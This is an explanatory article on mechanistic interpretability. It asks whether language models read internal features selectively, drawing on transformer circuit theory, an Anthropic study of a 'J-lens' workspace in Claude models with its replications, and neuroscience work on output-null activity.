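# Selective Use of Internal Representations in Language Models

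## What does it mean for part of a model to read a feature?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can often recover facts from these numbers that do not appear in the output, such as the language of a passage or the tense the next verb should have. Selective reading is the hypothesis that a model uses such a fact only in some of its parts, at some points in the text or for some tasks, and that elsewhere the fact is present in the activations but has no effect. The hypothesis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. If it is true, finding a concept inside a model is not enough to establish what the model does with it.

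### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then revises the vector at every token position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this process in a way that a lot of later work builds on. They call the changing vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel that does no processing itself but through which all layers communicate.

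Layers change the stream by addition. If h is the stream at one position as it enters a layer, the stream that leaves the layer is

h + (attention output) + (MLP output),

where the two additions come from the two halves of the layer. Over the whole stack, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written. This sum is exact, as Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, notes, so the input to any later component splits without remainder into contributions from identifiable sources. What one layer adds also stays in the stream until another layer actively subtracts it. Much of the content at a given depth may therefore be old.

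The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes three short vectors, called the query, key and value, from the stream at each position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position up to and including the current one, and softmax converts these scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, applies another linear map and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, while the values determine what it takes. Elhage and colleagues show that one can study the two separately, for instance by freezing the attention weights from one run and calculating what the head would copy under them.

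The second half of a layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes the dot product of the stream h with its input weights u, passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function g, and adds g(u · h) times its output direction to the stream. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a head brings features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP layer combines them into a feature for the bridge in San Francisco.

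After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It has one direction per token, and any part of the stream at right angles to all these directions contributes nothing to the prediction. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) trained nine small models that differed only in their random seed and found that most of the computation ran roughly at right angles to the vocabulary directions. Only the last few layers wrote the prediction onto those directions. Whatever the middle layers compute must therefore pass through other components before it can affect the output.

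A component is an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A component that adds information to the stream is a writer of that information, and a component whose output changes with it is a reader. A well-studied pair of heads shows both roles. In the sequence A B C A B, the natural continuation is C. An early head, the previous-token head, writes at each position which token came just before, so the stream at C contains the information that B preceded it. A later head, the induction head, forms a query at the second B that matches this information, attends to C and copies C forward as the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this pair as sufficient for the behaviour in a small two-layer model. The induction head reads the information about B through its keys, which determines where it attends, but it copies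 the identity of C.

### Features, directions and interventions

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, where computation happens, from features, the variables that activations represent. Most work on features assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in the stream. The projection of the stream onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of the direction strengthens it. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, but they also cite features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

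They also count a structure in the activations as a feature only if changing it affects the model's behaviour. This definition is too strong for studying selective reading, because it excludes by definition any feature that no component reads. The hypothesis needs a weaker definition, under which a feature is a property of the input or of the model's situation that the activations represent, whether or not anything later depends on it.

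Researchers usually look for a feature with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples and beats suitable baselines, that is good evidence that the activations contain the information. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, because Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation accesses.

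Evidence of use comes from changing the activations while the model runs:

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction v, so that h becomes h + αv.
- Ablation removes a component's output or a direction. For a direction v of length one, h becomes h − (h · v)v.
- Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input, and researchers measure how far the output moves.
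- Path patching does the same but delivers the replaced value only to chosen readers, while all other components receive the original.

### A causal definition of reading

A component reads a feature at a given place in the model if changing the feature there, with all else fixed, changes the component's output. A correlation between the feature and the output is not enough. For example, a neuron may fire whenever a passage is in Spanish because it responds to particular Spanish words, without depending on the direction that represents "this text is Spanish".

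For a small change, calculus gives the size of the effect:

effect ≈ (readout vector) · (change in activation).

The readout vector is the gradient of the component's output with respect to the stream. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes with one coordinate of the stream. For a neuron with input weights u and nonlinear function g, the gradient at stream vector h is g′(u · h) times u. The readout vector therefore lies along u, and the slope of g at the current input scales its length. Where g is flat, the readout vector is zero, whatever the neuron's weights.

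The same formula makes large surveys practical. Edge attribution patching multiplies the gradient of the model's performance by the difference between the activations of two runs. Barez and colleagues explain that it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every connection in a model, while path patching needs a separate run for each. The scores are less accurate, however, because a gradient describes small changes and can miss nonlinear effects and interactions between components.

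A feature can be present in the stream without a given part of the model reading it, as an invented example shows. The stream holds three numbers and starts at (1, 4, 2), and the feature has the direction (1, 0, 0). Reader A has the weights (2, 1, 0), reader B has the weights (0, 1, 1), and both receive the same stream.

| Stream | Probe for the feature | Input to A | Input to B |
|---|---|---|---|
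| Original: (1, 4, 2) | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| After adding 3 units of the feature: (4, 4, 2) | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| After ablating the feature: (0, 4, 2) | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Adding 3 units of the feature raises A's input by 6 and leaves B's unchanged. A and B receive the same vector, so a probe finds the feature equally well in what each receives, and its accuracy can't show that the feature has no effect on B. The table lists inputs but the definition concerns outputs, so the example also assumes that A is in a range of its nonlinear function where a larger input yields a larger output.

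Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, a study of how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones. They separate a feature's inherent readability, which depends on how little its direction overlaps with those of other features, from its actual readout, which depends on the weights downstream. In their toy model, the dot product of a reader's weights with the feature direction measures how strongly the reader relies on the feature. This dot product is 2 for A and 0 for B. If the three axes of the example are the only features, the feature has no overlap with the others and is as readable as possible, but B does not read it.

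The condition "with all else fixed" matters when A and B are in different layers. Suppose A comes first, its output equals its input, and it writes this output along (0, 0, 1). Adding 3 units of the feature then raises A's output by 6, which raises the third coordinate and therefore B's input by 6. B responds to the feature, but only through A. An experimenter who steers the stream and measures B would see a clear effect and might conclude that B reads the feature. If the experimenter holds A's output at its original value, as path patching allows, B's response returns to zero.

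Weights alone can also indicate which parts of a model might read a feature. Wang scores every pair of writer and reader by how well the writer's directions align with the reader's. For a single written direction and a single set of input weights, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. In the invented example, it is about 0.89 for the feature and A, and 0 for the feature and B. These scores show which channels the weights permit, but not which ones carry a signal on a given text, so a high score is only a reason to test for reading.

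### Four senses of "place"

In the claim that a model uses a feature "here", "here" can mean a token position, a layer, a component or a task. Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

Each token position has its own stream, but a feature at one position can take effect at a later one because attention heads carry information forward. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, researchers added a direction for the word "lightning" to the activations over a user's message. The model did not produce the word until the point in its reply where it reported which thought it had detected.

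Layers matter because a component can read only what earlier components have written. The same direction can also serve different purposes at different layers. In one task from the same study, the model needed the concept's directions in earlier layers to suppress mention of the concept, but it needed them only in late layers to name it.

The invented example isolates the third sense because A and B receive the stream at the same position and depth and differ only in their weights.

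Task or context is the loosest of the four. The feature is equally present while the model does two different tasks, but only one of them depends on it. In the Claude study, replacing a direction for "Spanish" with one for "French" changed the model's answers to questions about a passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. Such a difference has two possible explanations. The two tasks may use different components, each of which always reads or always ignores the feature, or the same component may respond to the feature in one context but not in the other. Only measurements on the components themselves can distinguish these explanations.

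### The hypothesis and its rivals

The loose claim that models read features selectively is almost trivially true. Each attention head reads only a small part of the residual stream, so nearly every feature has some component that ignores it. A testable version of the claim is that, for many features, the same change to a feature affects some components or tasks far more than others, even where the feature is equally present. The less affected ones must also not depend on the same concept in another form.

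We also need a standard for calling a reader "unmoved", because its response is rarely exactly zero outside invented examples. Wang shows that the squared alignment between a reader and a randomly rotated writer averages 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768, this corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.04. Transformers also rescale the stream before each component receives it, so a large addition in any direction slightly shrinks everything else the component receives. A fair test therefore compares a reader's response to the feature with its response to random vectors of the same length.

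A transformer's architecture allows some components to read a feature that others ignore. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), researchers installed two components in a transformer and used a randomly drawn direction to carry a signal between them. Nothing else in the model was oriented to read it. Their baseline model used only about a quarter of the residual stream's width, which leaves ample room for signals like this. The experiment shows that selective reading can exist, but whether ordinary training produces it, and for which features, is an empirical question.

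One rival account is broadcast, in which many different components read the feature wherever it appears. The Claude study argues that a small, privileged set of representations works this way. In that study, swapping a single direction for France with one for China could change the model's answers about capital, language and continent. If a feature is broadcast, changing it by the same amount anywhere it is present will affect a wide range of components. If most features were broadcast, selective reading would be false as a general account. Some features may be broadcast while others are not, and the proportions are unknown.

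A second rival hypothesis is that the feature is a by-product. The model computes it, or computes something else from which a probe can reconstruct it, but no component reads it. This is plausible because information persists by default in the additive residual stream. If the hypothesis is right, then in any task, changing the feature should affect no component more than changing a random direction does. Finding one component that reliably reads the feature would refute the hypothesis for that feature, but negative results can only make it more likely, since a component might still read the feature in an untested task.

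The remaining alternative explanation, and the hardest to rule out, is that the model may hold several representations of one concept, each read by different components. Suppose that in the invented example the concept adds 3 units along (1, 0, 0) and another 3 along (0, 0, 1). Ablating the first direction does not change B's input, so B did not need that direction. B still used the concept, however, because removing the second copy lowers its input by 3. Barez and colleagues give the same warning about ablation in real models. Performance may stay the same even if the model used the ablated information, because a redundant representation or another pathway may preserve the behaviour.

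*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) shows that removing one direction can leave much of an effect in place. The researchers patched the stream from a run that involved one language into a run that involved another, which often made the model give the answer that fitted the first language. When they repeated the patch with the first language's direction removed, the rate of such answers fell by 19 to 46 per cent. Removing other languages' directions did not have the same effect, so the first language's direction did contribute to the result. But at least half of the patch's effect remained, carried by something else in the stream that the researchers did not identify.

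## Can a model use a concept for one task and ignore it in another?

The most direct evidence that a model can do this comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the source of several examples above. In this study, published in July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same kind of passage with different questions, changed one concept in the model's activations and recorded which answers changed. The strength of this evidence depends on how they located the concept and exactly what they changed.

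### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. Like the readout vector, it starts from the idea that a small change to the stream at one position spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer stream at that position and later ones. For small changes, this relationship is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it.

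The Jacobian for a single text mixes two things: the model's general tendency to say a word and the particular use that this text makes of the concept. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, over every starting position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t)

This gives one matrix J_ℓ for each layer ℓ. Multiplying it by the unembedding W_U produces W_U J_ℓ, which has one row per token, and each row is that token's J-lens vector. A small push along the vector for "Spanish" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "Spanish" now or later. Because the vector is in effect a readout vector averaged over many contexts, a direction that matters on average may have no effect in the task at hand.

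The lens also works as a readout. For an activation h_ℓ, the researchers compute

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, and sort the vocabulary by the result. The top of the list names the words that the activation disposes the model to say. When Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high in the middle layers, although it occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last, the lists are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From about layer 92 they simply give the next token. The researchers call the band in between the workspace, after a theory in neuroscience which holds that a thought becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that many specialised processes can read.

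The researchers define J-space as the set of activations that are sums of at most k J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients, where k is usually 25 or less. They restrict the sums because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted sums of J-lens vectors could produce any activation. For an activation outside J-space, a search procedure picks the few J-lens vectors that together approximate it best. Their sum is the activation's J-space part, and the rest is the remainder. The J-space part never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, after a correction for what random directions would explain.

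### How the coordinate swap works

To exchange one concept for another, the researchers take the J-lens vectors of a source word and a target word, v_s and v_t. They find the coefficients c_s and c_t for which c_s v_s + c_t v_t comes closest to the activation h. Then they exchange the two coefficients and leave the rest of h alone. Written out, the new activation is

h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

Suppose the vector for "Spanish" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "French" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the stream is (5.6, 0.8, 2). The coefficients are then 5 for Spanish and 1 for French. Exchanging them changes the stream to (4, 4, 2). The third coordinate stays at 2 because its axis is at right angles to both vectors. A component with input weights (0, 0, 1) therefore receives 2 before and after the exchange, and would not respond to it even if the third coordinate also carried the information that the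 passage is Spanish.

Under this formula, the size of the change is also proportional to the difference between the two coefficients, so the swap does almost nothing if neither word is already active.

### One passage, four tasks

Gurnee and colleagues' central experiment used eight short prose passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The model was given four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or judge whether the passage switched languages partway through. In each case, they swapped the passage's true language for another across the tokens of the question. The results for a Spanish passage with French swapped in were as follows.

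| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (a French sentence is inserted) | Yes | Yes |

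Across all eight passages, the answers in the first four rows followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and detection of the foreign sentence hardly changed. The language's name appeared among the J-lens's top words at comparable rates in all the tasks, so the J-lens output alone gave no reason to expect this difference.

The answers to the author, greeting and currency questions rule out the possibility that the swap merely pushed the model to say "French", since that would have made these answers wrong. The model produced a French author and a French greeting, so later components must have computed these answers from the exchanged value.

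The unaffected tasks are harder to interpret because the swap changed activations only at the question tokens. The passage tokens kept their original activations, and attention heads can still read information from them. A model continuing a Spanish text can attend to dozens of Spanish words in the passage, plus each new one it writes, so it may not depend on the summary of the language at the question tokens. That would be selective reading by position, but it would not show whether the continuation uses the "Spanish" direction at the passage tokens.

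The foreign-sentence task has its own weakness. The swap exchanges the two languages' coefficients, although the researchers describe it as overwriting the surrounding language to match the inserted sentence. If the question tokens carry both languages, each takes on the other's coefficient, and both languages are still present afterwards. "Yes" would then remain the natural answer even for a model that used these directions. Setting both languages' coefficients to the same value would be more informative.

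The swap may also have been smaller in some tasks. A concept can appear in the ranked list about as often in one task as in another but have different coefficients at the question tokens, and the coefficients determine how far the swap moves the activation.

### A count that appears only when the question needs it

In a companion experiment, the model read a passage broken into lines of similar length, and the researchers gave it one of three tasks: continue the text with line breaks in the right place, state how many characters a line contains, or give the first letter of that number written as a word. All three tasks depend on the length of the line. This time the researchers applied the swap at every position, mapping each number from 40 to 49 onto the corresponding number from 60 to 69.

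In one example, the swap changed the model's answer from "46" to "65". When asked for the number's first letter, the model changed its answer from "F" to "S", which is correct for any number in the sixties. The position of the line break did not change. This pattern held across eleven passages. Without the swap, the model performed all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

Unlike the name of the language, the count was not equally available in the three tasks. When the model only had to continue the text, number words were essentially absent from the J-lens. They appeared at twenty positions when the model had to give the count, and at even more when it had to work out the first letter, although in that case it never output a number. The line break therefore did not move, as the formula for the swap predicts, because all the coefficients were near zero and there was almost nothing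 to exchange.

The model must still have used the line's length to break the text in the right place. The experiment therefore shows a model using a concept in one form for one task and copying it into another form when a question requires it, rather than ignoring the concept. In the language experiment, the concept's name was present in J-space during the unaffected tasks, but the researchers changed it at only some positions. A clean demonstration of selective reading would need both a concept that is present throughout and a swap that covers every position, and neither experiment has both.

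Other tests confirm that the task determines what enters J-space. In one pair of prompts, the model read the same passage leading up to an adjective and had to either predict the next word or name its part of speech. It predicted an adjective in the first case, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only in the second. The same pattern held for tense, British spelling, tone and several other properties. In every case the predicted next word fit the property, so the model was using the property even when its name did not appear in the lens.

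### Selectivity by position and by layer

The injected-thought experiment tests whether the same addition to the stream matters at some points in a reply but not at others. The researchers told the model in the prompt that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report anything it noticed. They then wrote the start of the reply, up to where the model had to name the thought. Without intervention, the model most often chose "elephant", which already ranked high in the lens at a comma in the user's message. This suggested that the model was drawing on J-space at those earlier positions.

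Researchers tested this by adding the J-lens vector of a chosen word across the user's message. Across a hundred concepts, the model named the injected word in most trials. As in the "lightning" example, the word appeared only when the model gave its report, even though the added vector was available throughout.

The researchers also found some of the components that carry the concept to the report. They selected the 1 per cent of attention heads in the workspace layers that were best suited to copying J-lens vectors from one position to another. Setting these heads' outputs to zero reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. This comes closer than the language experiment to identifying the components that read the concept, although it still measures them by the model's final output. At the other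 positions in the reply, some components may have responded to "lightning" without making it a plausible next word.

A model's selective use of a concept can vary by layer, as in a task where a sentence implies a concept without naming it. For example, a description of croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France. In one version of the task, the model had to name the implied country, and in the other, it had to name a different country. The researchers kept 63 items on which the model did both reliably. They then ablated the implied concept's J-lens vector in either the early part of the workspace (layers 38 to 54) or the late part (layers 75 to 92).

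Late ablation made the model less likely to name the concept, whether the task was to name it or avoid it, as expected if these layers prepare the word for output. Early ablation had almost no effect when the task was to name the concept, but made the model name it about five times as often when the task was to avoid it. A disturbance of equal size along the vector for a different concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect.

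The model could still do the naming task after researchers ablated the early J-lens vector, even though the task depends on the late J-lens vector. The late layers must therefore have built their vector from something other than the early one. The concept of France was still in the model in another form, and the model used that form for naming.

### One swap, many functions

The study's evidence for broadcast goes beyond the swap of France for China. The researchers chose four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and number words) and wrote four prompts for each kind. Each of the four prompts applied a different function, such as naming a country's capital. The researchers then made the same swap regardless of the function. If every function uses the same direction, each should return the answer for the new concept.

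This happened in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Success varied widely by kind of concept. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, swaps between months sometimes succeeded, swaps between animals rarely did, and swaps between number words failed in all 48 trials.

The best predictor of a swap's success was how strongly the concept's J-lens vector was present beforehand. Countries had the highest values and number words the lowest. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the result with number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside J-space, or the directions it uses for them may not line up with the J-lens vectors of the number words. If the second explanation is right, the swap did not replace the model's representation of the number, and the experiment provides little evidence about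 how many components read it.

A longer calculation shows that numbers can be inside J-space at one step and outside it at another. Sonnet 4.5 answers "(4+17)*2+7=" with 49. Exchanging the J-lens vectors for 4 or 17 with those of other numbers had essentially no effect on the answer. But replacing the intermediate result 21 with 63 made 133 the top answer (63 × 2 + 7), and replacing 42 with 63 made it 70 (63 + 7). Later components evidently took the new number as input and applied whatever operation came next.

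Factual questions with an unstated middle step give similar results. To say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model must first identify the animal as a spider, and swapping "spider" for "ant" at that step changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping the middle step produced the corresponding new answer in 70 per cent of cases on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

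When the researchers compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer itself at different depths, the middle-step swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. This suggests that the middle-step swap does not work merely by inserting the answer, as it might if the vector for "ant" already contained a little of "6". In that case, the two swaps should have worked at the same depth.

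These experiments are consistent with the language experiment, because a representation can serve many tasks without serving all of them. The model uses "France" to answer questions about capitals, languages and continents, and "Spanish" to answer questions about authors and currencies, but it seems to use something else to continue a text. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the model's weights amplify J-lens vectors more than most directions, which would make these vectors available to many components without forcing any particular one to use them.

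### What the unaffected tasks may be reading

A J-lens vector is only a small part of what the model's activations contain about a concept. To measure this, the researchers recorded the residual stream just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over a hundred other concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, made up of 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

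They gave both parts the same length and used each for swaps in a simple reporting task, in which the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and then names it. A swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's top five answers. They made the same comparison on two-step questions, using a probe for the unstated middle concept, and counted a swap as successful if the new answer ranked first.

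| What the researchers swapped | Success in reports | Success in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row comes from a control called clamping. The researchers swapped the remainder while holding the coefficients of the relevant J-lens vectors at their values from the undisturbed run, which stopped later layers from writing the new concept into J-space. The remainder then lost nearly all its influence, so most of what it contributed to the answer in these tasks passed through J-space.

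This is good evidence that reports and two-step answers depend on a small part of the concept's representation. But swapping the remainder can still change 28 per cent of the answers by way of J-space, so some component must read the remainder and write the concept into J-space. Reports and two-step questions are also the tasks that the J-lens swap could already redirect. The natural next step is to apply the same split to continuation, by swapping the remainder of "Spanish" for the remainder of "French" at every position while holding J-space fixed, and to see whether the model switches language. If it did, the continuation would be using the concept through the part of its representation outside J-space.

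One part of the model's activations seems to follow what the model has been told to think about, and another part follows what the text is actually like. In one experiment, researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and did the same for tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. They tracked the word for the imagined property in the J-lens. They also tracked a probe for the real property, after removing the probe's J-space part. The instruction raised the word by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe by six, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. The model could sensibly rely on the part that follows the actual text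 when it continues a Spanish passage.

The J-lens can also miss a concept whose name takes several tokens, because it has vectors only for single tokens. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian", and swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not make it answer "German". The researchers then built a vector for each whole name from the average activation in passages where that name was about to come next, adjusted for the normal variation between activations. Swapping these vectors changed the answer. The researchers could have wrongly concluded from the J-lens swap alone that the model does not use the composer's identity to find his nationality.

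### Removing J-space altogether

Changing a single word reveals little about how much of a model's work depends on J-space in general, so the researchers ran a broader test. They ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, over a narrower or wider band of layers, and scored Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. They did not ablate vectors for words the unmodified model was about to say, so that the ablation would disrupt internal reasoning rather than output.

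Even the heaviest ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judging grammaticality, picking the odd one out, or finding an answer in a given text. It reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. Scores for translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, decoding a simple cipher and open trivia questions all fell well below those of the unablated Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics dropped much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps held the intermediate results instead.

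The tasks do fall into two groups, but Gurnee and colleagues' description of these as automatic processing and flexible reasoning does not quite fit. Performance on knowledge questions held up in multiple-choice form but fell in open form, which suggests that it depends on whether the model has to produce an answer as well as on the kind of thinking involved. The tasks where performance held up mostly require the model to choose or copy something, whereas several of those where it fell require writing. The researchers say they cannot predict whether a new task will need J-space. They suggest calling a computation automatic if it does not, but that definition cannot also explain why some tasks do not need J-space.

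The battery also provides less evidence about selective reading than the swaps do. The ablated words differ across tasks and positions, so a stable score does not show that the model ignored any particular concept available to it.

### Is J-space a separate place at all?

One objection to the definition of J-space is that if J-lens vectors together span the entire residual stream, every activation is a combination of them, so it is hard to see what it means for a concept to be "outside" J-space. J-space is not a separate channel in the stream in the ordinary geometrical sense, although its name suggests one.

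The researchers argue that J-space excludes most activations because it limits how many J-lens vectors can be combined. Any activation can be a sum of thousands of these vectors, but few activations lie close to a sum of 25. The researchers define J-space as a union of cones, each containing all the non-negative combinations of one particular choice of k vectors. An activation's distance from J-space is its distance from the nearest cone. To check that 25 is not arbitrary, they added vectors until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. The median number of vectors at that point was about 25 in the workspace layers and close to zero in the first third of the network.

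The split is meaningful, but its boundary depends partly on the method. J-lens vectors overlap, so different selections can fit the same activation almost equally well, and the search picks one of them step by step. A different k would also move part of the activation from one side of the split to the other. The clamping results are stronger evidence than the geometry, because they show that holding a few specific coefficients fixed blocks an effect. They support the claim that certain directions matter for certain tasks, which could be true even if the stream does not have two compartments.

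### Reviews, replications and looped models

Anthropic invited several outside comments, including *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who co-wrote the transformer framework described in the previous section. Nanda accepts the central claim that the model keeps intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives access to it. He is less sure of the more detailed claims about the structure of J-space, and suspects that those results could have other explanations or might not hold for other models.

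Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, using 25 texts to compute the lens instead of a thousand. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. Telling the model to think about a concept was moderately successful in making it appear in the lens, and tests with unstated intermediate words in other languages worked. The results on rhyme planning and multi-step arithmetic did not replicate, which Nanda says may be due to errors on his side or to a weaker model.

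On two-step questions in Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are closely related, the model may not need to work out the country before the capital, and swapping one partly swaps the other. The difference in depth in the Claude study is evidence against this explanation there, but the Qwen result shows that a successful swap doesn't always prove the model used an intermediate step. The list of replicated experiments doesn't include the four language tasks or the line lengths, so the evidence for selectivity between tasks still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

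The review also affects how to interpret the negative results. Nanda expects errors in the J-lens to matter more for interventions than for reading, because an ablation along a slightly wrong direction removes only a fraction of the concept. He adds that a shared direction is useful when many circuits produce and consume a concept, but less so when one circuit passes it to just one other. A separate connection of this kind could carry "this text is Spanish" to whatever continues the text, and there would be no particular reason to expect the J-lens to find it.

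Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, report further evidence from two transformers that pass the stream through the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its full stack of 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 repeated a core of four layers sixteen times in their experiments. According to the paper, both models have representations that they can put into words, that respond to steering, and that they use selectively. This suggests that this organisation does not depend on separate weights for each layer.

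Their results also show how an intervention can fail even when the concept matters. In Ouro, each loop tends to rebuild the original content, so a change lasts only if it is continued through all the remaining loops. In Huginn, a change acts only within about two repetitions of the core. Huginn could put concepts it had computed itself into words in 98 per cent of cases, but in 97 attempts it never named a concept that the researchers had injected. A failed injection in such a model is therefore poor evidence that the model cannot report the concept when it arises normally.

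A lens can miss content for similar reasons. Wang and Reid gave Ouro a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot. The model represented "Italy" in its second and third loops, but the averaged Jacobian from the second to the third did not carry the concept across. They also describe an ablation that seemed to have no effect until they removed ten directions instead of one. The language swap exchanged only one pair of directions, and only at the question tokens, so it may also have been too narrow to affect the two tasks that it left unchanged.

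## How can a component ignore a feature in its input?

Claude kept writing Spanish after researchers swapped its directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the question tokens. The researchers recorded only what the model wrote, and several internal mechanisms could have produced that result. An experimenter can tell them apart by varying the size of the intervention, the context, the layer or the direction, because each mechanism should produce a different response. In most of them, a component's output stays the same when the feature changes, but in cancellation, individual components respond and their effects on the model's output offset each other.

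### Weights at right angles to the feature

Reader B in the earlier invented example ignores the feature because its weights are at right angles to the feature's direction. In any text, its response should stay the same whether the experimenter adds 3 units of the feature or 300, apart from the slight effect of the rescaling that precedes each layer. The experimenter could predict this from the weights before running the model.

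Components commonly ignore some directions in their input. In GPT-2 small, each attention head compresses the 768-dimensional residual stream into a 64-dimensional value vector, so at least 704 dimensions of the stream have no effect on the values it copies. Selective use depends on whether the network puts a feature in directions that one component ignores and another uses.

Neuroscientists have studied a similar question in the brain. When a monkey knows where it is about to reach but has to wait for a signal, the motor areas of its cortex are active but its arm stays still, even though these areas project to the spinal cord. In 2014, Kaufman and colleagues proposed that the activity of these neurons changes together in combinations to which the muscles do not respond. The standard explanation had been that the activity is a weak version of the movement command and stays below a threshold.

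Suppose the drive to a muscle is the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If the rates go from 10 and 10 to 14 and 6, both neurons have changed but the drive is still 20. If they go to 14 and 10, the drive rises to 24. Neuroscientists call a change output-null if it doesn't affect the drive and output-potent if it does. In general, if a matrix W converts neural activity into muscle activity, a change δ is output-null when Wδ = 0. The brain has far more neurons than muscles, so such changes must exist. Neuroscientists hypothesize that the brain uses them to prepare a movement without starting it.

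Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, describes an experiment in which Kaufman and colleagues recorded from the dorsal premotor and primary motor cortex of monkeys that made straight and curved reaches after a delay. They identified the combinations of neurons that best predicted muscle activity. During the delay, neural activity stayed largely outside these combinations.

The test depends on an estimate of how the cortex drives the muscles, and an error in that estimate could put activity in the wrong category. A brain-computer interface avoids this problem. In the experiments in *Constraints on neural redundancy*, tens of neurons controlled a cursor, and the experimenters chose the formula that converted neural activity into cursor movement, so they knew exactly which changes in activity were output-null. A transformer offers the same advantage because researchers can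 inspect every component's weights.

According to *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of this research, output-null activity does not drive movement directly but is essential to the computation that produces it. Other neurons can use activity that has no effect on the muscles. Lebedev also objects that Kaufman and colleagues' model appears to contradict some earlier results.

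In *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to communication between two areas of the cortex. They studied V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V2, which receives much of V1's output. They found that fluctuations in V2 were related to only a small set of V1's activity patterns, which they call a communication subspace. V1 varied most in other patterns, so its neurons could fluctuate strongly together without a matching change in V2.

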